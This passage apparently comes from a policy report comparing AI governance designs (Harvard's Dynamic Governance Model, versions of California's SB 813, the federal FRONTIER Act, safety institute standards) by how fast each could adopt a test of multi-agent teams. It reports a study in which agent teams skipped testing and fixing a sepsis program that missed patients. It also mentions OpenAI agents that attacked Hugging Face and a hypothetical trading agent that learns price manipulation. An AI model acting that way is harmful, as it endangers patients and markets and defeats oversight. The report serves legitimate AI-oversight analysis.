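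Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it if they noticed. Single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams across the five models, but the difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This is a correlation, and the model that labelled the behaviours had been told how each run turned out.

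The experiments with remedies are better evidence. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the team's sepsis score by about 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to about 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in the news task.

The study shows that tests of single agents can miss a serious problem, but not that every team is less safe. The researchers tested only Claude models, chose software tasks on which an earlier study had found a gap, and built those tasks so that safety conflicted with another goal. They released their code, so other laboratories can check the results, but it was written for Anthropic's agent tools, and running it on other companies' models would take extra engineering.

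### What a team test would require

This evidence supports requiring developers to test teams of agents and report the results more strongly than it supports requiring them to organise teams in a particular way. A sensible first rule would require a developer to run several kinds of task with both a single agent and a standard team, and publish both scores. If developers reported only the gap between the scores, a model could look good because its single agent was as careless as its team.

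The rule would also have to specify the size of the team, who can message whom, and whether one agent is responsible for safety. Otherwise, a developer could add a safety lead for the test and leave it out of the product. The rule could set a maximum gap later, once laboratories had tested models from other companies.

Suppose that a university researcher with no seat on any committee proposes this team test.

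### Harvard's Dynamic Governance Model

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, proposes a cycle that begins when the government sets a policy goal. Public agencies, companies, academics and civil society groups then write evaluation standards together. Independent auditors certify AI systems against the standards, while legislatures, agencies and courts settle who is liable for harm. The groups that wrote the standards revise them using what they learn from audits and enforcement.

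A shorter account, *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025), includes an invented example in which a financial firm's trading agent learns to place orders and then cancel them, an illegal way of moving prices. Regulators notice unusual price swings, and an outside auditor finds the cause. The financial regulator then works with companies and civil society groups on a new standard that requires firms to test for such manipulation. Firms that ignore the standard face legal liability.

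The team test would be harder to start, because the evidence comes from a laboratory and no regulator has seen anything go wrong. The process can begin at any stage, so an auditor could raise the problem. But the researcher has no right to an answer, and she would first have to interest an auditor or a government agency.

The partnership would then draft the test. Carvão and colleagues do not specify how its members would vote, so it is unclear whether developers could block it. They propose protections against capture, including balanced membership, rotating leadership, disclosure of contacts between regulators and companies, and waiting periods before regulators take industry jobs. These are useful, but in the committee of twenty described earlier, the voting rule alone determined whether a new duty passed.

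The model's legal force is also uncertain. Its designers call it "extra-regulatory" and say it needs no additional state bureaucracy, yet the working paper calls for a new standard-setting entity and "decisive congressional action". An existing regulator could perhaps require the team test for products it already oversees, such as medical software, but a rule for all frontier models would probably need a new law.

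The working paper gives no timetable for revising a standard, so the timings here are estimates. An established partnership might publish the team test within nine to twelve months, but a binding rule could easily take more than two years. It might take even longer to have enough qualified auditors, since Carvão and colleagues expect the audit market to mature over decades.

### How California's SB 813 changed

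California's SB 813 went through several designs before it became law (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In 2025 the bill would have let the state attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements, much like the private regulators in a regulatory market.

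Certification would have protected developers in court. In an early version, it was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

In January 2026 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the private regulators with a state commission that would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The presumption about reasonable care was also removed.

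The version of 16 June gave the commission the larger job of writing standards for AI auditors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the seven members would have been:

- one person from an AI business with more than 100 workers, and one from a smaller business;
- an academic who studies AI safety;
- one representative of civil society and one of workers;
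- the president of the state accountancy board, or a deputy;
- the attorney general, or a deputy.

The commission would have written two tiers of standards and reviewed them at least once a year. The minimum compliance standard would have shown whether a system met state law, and the advanced safety standard whether it substantially exceeded the minimum and followed emerging best practice. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to judge the advanced tier.

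Of the five designs, this version would have given the researcher the clearest route. The commission had to create a process for independent experts to submit advanced standards, so she could have proposed the team test herself. Working groups would have advised on the text. Businesses held two of the seven seats, too few to block the test if the commission decided by majority vote.

With yearly reviews and six months for drafting, the average wait would have been about a year. The commission did not have to exist until July 2027, so mid-2028 is a reasonable estimate for the first team test. Even then, developers could have ignored the test if state law did not require tests of teams, because it would have belonged in the voluntary advanced tier.

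### The Chamber of Commerce's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June version unless the author amended it. The Chamber argued that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies, by contrast, can bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

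It also objected that the procedure for adopting standards was unclear. California's Administrative Procedure Act provides for public notice, comments and judicial review when agencies make rules, but the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the Act. Nor did it specify whether the commission's standards were advice, benchmarks that companies would have to meet in practice, or conditions for complying with other laws.

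Supporters emphasised that the commission could adapt. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements in a statute could become obsolete before anyone implements them, while a standing body could update its standards with help from independent experts. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, wrote that the state would set the desired outcomes and accredited experts would check whether AI systems achieved them.

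These arguments partly answer the objection about expertise, because the seven members would not have had to do all the technical work. FASB, the American accounting standard-setter, also has seven members and writes rules for companies in every industry, but its members work full-time and have a substantial staff. California's commission needed staff and good working groups more than it needed extra members. One working group of people who build and test agents could probably have drafted the team test.

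The supporters do not answer the objection about procedure. The commission had no duty to publish drafts or respond to comments, so a small developer or a patients' group might have learned about the team test only after the commission adopted it. A formal comment process would have been worth a delay of perhaps six months.

TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill outright, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It warned that developers would face several sets of "best practices" that might be technically incompatible. That complaint would be fair if California tested teams of nine and Connecticut tested teams of four, but states could avoid the problem by adopting a common test.

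Before the hearing on 1 July, the committee's staff suggested meeting the Chamber's concerns by making the commission a fuller part of an existing agency, or by having working groups draft individual standards for it to consider. The staff also suggested adopting standards through the Administrative Procedure Act. McNerney agreed to smaller changes at that stage. One replaced the yearly review with a duty to review standards "regularly", so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing a growing number of documents. This change would also have removed the only deadline for reconsidering a standard that did not cover teams.

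The Legislature later dropped the commission and its two tiers of standards and gave a narrower job to the state's Government Operations Agency. The final law relies on an existing agency and working groups, much as the committee's staff had suggested. The Chamber's objections are therefore a likely reason for the change, although the amendments do not state one.

### What California enacted

SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework", and the enacted text confirms this. By 1 January 2028 the agency must develop application requirements and criteria for IVOs, and procedures for suspending or removing them. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and the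 agency does not have to write safety standards for AI models.

This makes the team test very easy to adopt. The researcher would need to persuade only one IVO, which could probably add the test in about three months without a committee vote. No developer could block the change, but one that disliked the test could hire a different IVO or none, because the law explicitly does not require anyone to use an IVO. If the agency takes until its deadline to prepare the criteria, a designated IVO would probably run the first team test around spring 2028.

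The law gives developers a small incentive to take part. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, but it does not settle the case. This protection is much weaker than that in the 2025 versions, but it is safer for the public because a developer could not use an outdated certificate to shift the burden of proof onto an injured patient.

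The test could become binding indirectly. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. If the team test became common practice and a developer added it to its framework, the test would bind that developer until it revised the framework.

Public participation weakened when the commission disappeared. The agency's working groups must include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency should consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate", but the law does not guarantee them a seat.

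The agency oversees the IVOs, which examine the developers that hire them. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on funding changes that could affect its independence. It may accept payment from a developer at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

Team tests would threaten that independence because they use so much computing. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to an article on *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. A developer could follow the rule on payment and still offer fewer free credits after a bad report.

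### Federal licences for verifiers

Federal proposals would make outside assessment compulsory for some developers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license IVOs, and each large frontier developer would have to retain one twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its safety framework was adequate. Developers would have to provide unredacted records, and the centre could refer violations to the attorney general.

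The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, each large developer would hire an auditor to certify that it followed its own framework. Licensed IVOs would also judge whether the very largest developers' frameworks were adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed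 an imminent catastrophic risk, and states could not impose new duties on auditing, transparency or incident reporting.

Congress has not passed the bill, and Trahan has since revised it. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place. Two other proposals would give the government a more direct role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

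Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the researcher could take the team test to an IVO, as in California. She could also ask the Commerce Department to license only IVOs that can test teams. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and supports the federal bill, praises this flexibility because the statute would not fix a single testing method. A very large developer could look for an IVO that didn't use the test, but it could not avoid assessment. If the department required every IVO to test teams, the developer could not easily avoid that kind of test either.

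The finding might still fall outside the IVOs' job, which is to assess catastrophic risk. Faulty sepsis programs could kill patients one at a time in many hospitals without any single event looking like a catastrophe. To justify the team test, an IVO would probably need evidence that teams are also less safe when asked to help with, say, a cyberattack, which Srinivasan and colleagues did not test.

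Customers might not see the results either. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the July bill would exempt IVOs' reports to the government from freedom of information requests and give IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits. Some immunity is reasonable, because an IVO that fears a lawsuit may avoid difficult cases. Companies that build teams of agents need to know how those teams perform, so Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, which the California committee quotes, would suit the team test better. Under that proposal, evaluators would publish their reviews and remain mostly free to publish concerns, as long as they protected confidential information.

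The speed of the response would depend on the government office as well as the IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would run the system. An understaffed office would take longer to license IVOs and might not notice when their methods became obsolete.

If Congress passed a law in mid-2027, licensing took a year and IVOs assessed developers twice a year, the first team test might take place around the end of 2028. Once the system was running, the average wait could fall to six months, with three for an IVO to prepare the test and three until the next assessment. These are estimates, and Congress may not pass any of the bills.

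### Standards led by government institutes

Government AI institutes could test teams before any legislature acts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three international arrangements and rates them, by judgement rather than measurement, for responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise.

In the first arrangement, institutes in the eleven jurisdictions that signed the Seoul Declaration write standards for themselves. These jurisdictions include the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States. The paper rates this arrangement high for responsiveness and expertise but low for legitimacy, because most members are rich countries with similar political interests. The arrangement would suit technical tests and safety thresholds.

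The team test fits this arrangement well, because the existing network of institutes has already tested single agents jointly. If one institute took up the researcher's idea, several could run the test on models from different companies, which would address the main limit of the original study. The network published its first detailed guidance five months after its general points of agreement, so it seems reasonable to expect a published team test within about a year.

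Political support is less certain than it was in 2024. The United States did not take part in the latest joint test, even though many of the leading models are American. Most institutes would also need a broader mandate and more staff to set standards. Companies and civil society groups would have no guaranteed vote, so the institutes should publish the draft and answer comments before finalizing it.

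The second arrangement adds China, through talks with either the whole group or the United States alone. The paper rates it medium for responsiveness and legitimacy and high for expertise. Chinese laboratories could show whether the finding holds for their models, but either government could stop the work, and negotiators would probably meet in private. According to the paper, this arrangement is most useful for building trust, for example through common plans for responding to incidents. The estimate of two to three years for a joint team test is very rough because it depends on relations between the two governments.

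In the third arrangement, the institutes advise their national standards bodies, which vote in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The paper rates this arrangement high for legitimacy because the committee had 39 participating members in 2024, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. It gets low ratings for responsiveness and expertise, though the expertise rating may be a little harsh, because national bodies can appoint outside specialists. Still, a standard for team tests would probably take three to four years, and national bodies could vote it down.

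The three arrangements could work together. After a year, the network could publish a dated version of the team test and submit it to SC 42, which might start with something simpler, such as a common definition of an agent team. The European Commission may be able to make the test binding most directly, because the AI Act already requires state-of-the-art evaluation protocols and the AI Office could treat the test as evidence of what now counts as state of the art.

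### The designs compared

The times in this table are estimates. The first figure is the time from November 2026 to the first published or completed team test. Any second figure assumes that the necessary organisations already exist. The estimate for the June version of SB 813 assumes that California had enacted it.

| Design | Likely time to act (estimates) | Legal force | Breadth of participation | Main weakness |
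|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Governance Model | More than 2 years; 9 to 12 months once a partnership exists | None until a legislature, agency or court relies on the standard | Broad: government, companies, academics and civil society | No voting rule or timetable |
| SB 813, June 2026 version | About 20 months; 1 year once the commission is working | Voluntary for a team test | Seven members, including civil society and workers, with advice from working groups | Limited staff and an unclear procedure for adopting standards |
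| SB 813 as enacted | About 17 months; 3 months once IVOs exist | Voluntary, though an audit can count as evidence in court | Company engineers and safety experts in working groups; no guaranteed seat for civil society | Developers can ignore the test |
| Federal licensing of IVOs, July 2026 version | About 2 years if Congress acts by mid-2027; 6 months once licensing works | Compulsory assessment for very large developers | Narrow: mainly officials, IVOs and developers | Covers only catastrophic risk, and reports may stay confidential |
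| Standards led by government institutes | About 1 year through the network; 2 to 3 years with China; 3 to 4 years through ISO/IEC | None until a law, regulator or contract adopts the test | Narrow in the network, broad among countries in ISO/IEC | The fastest arrangement excludes most countries and gives outsiders no vote |
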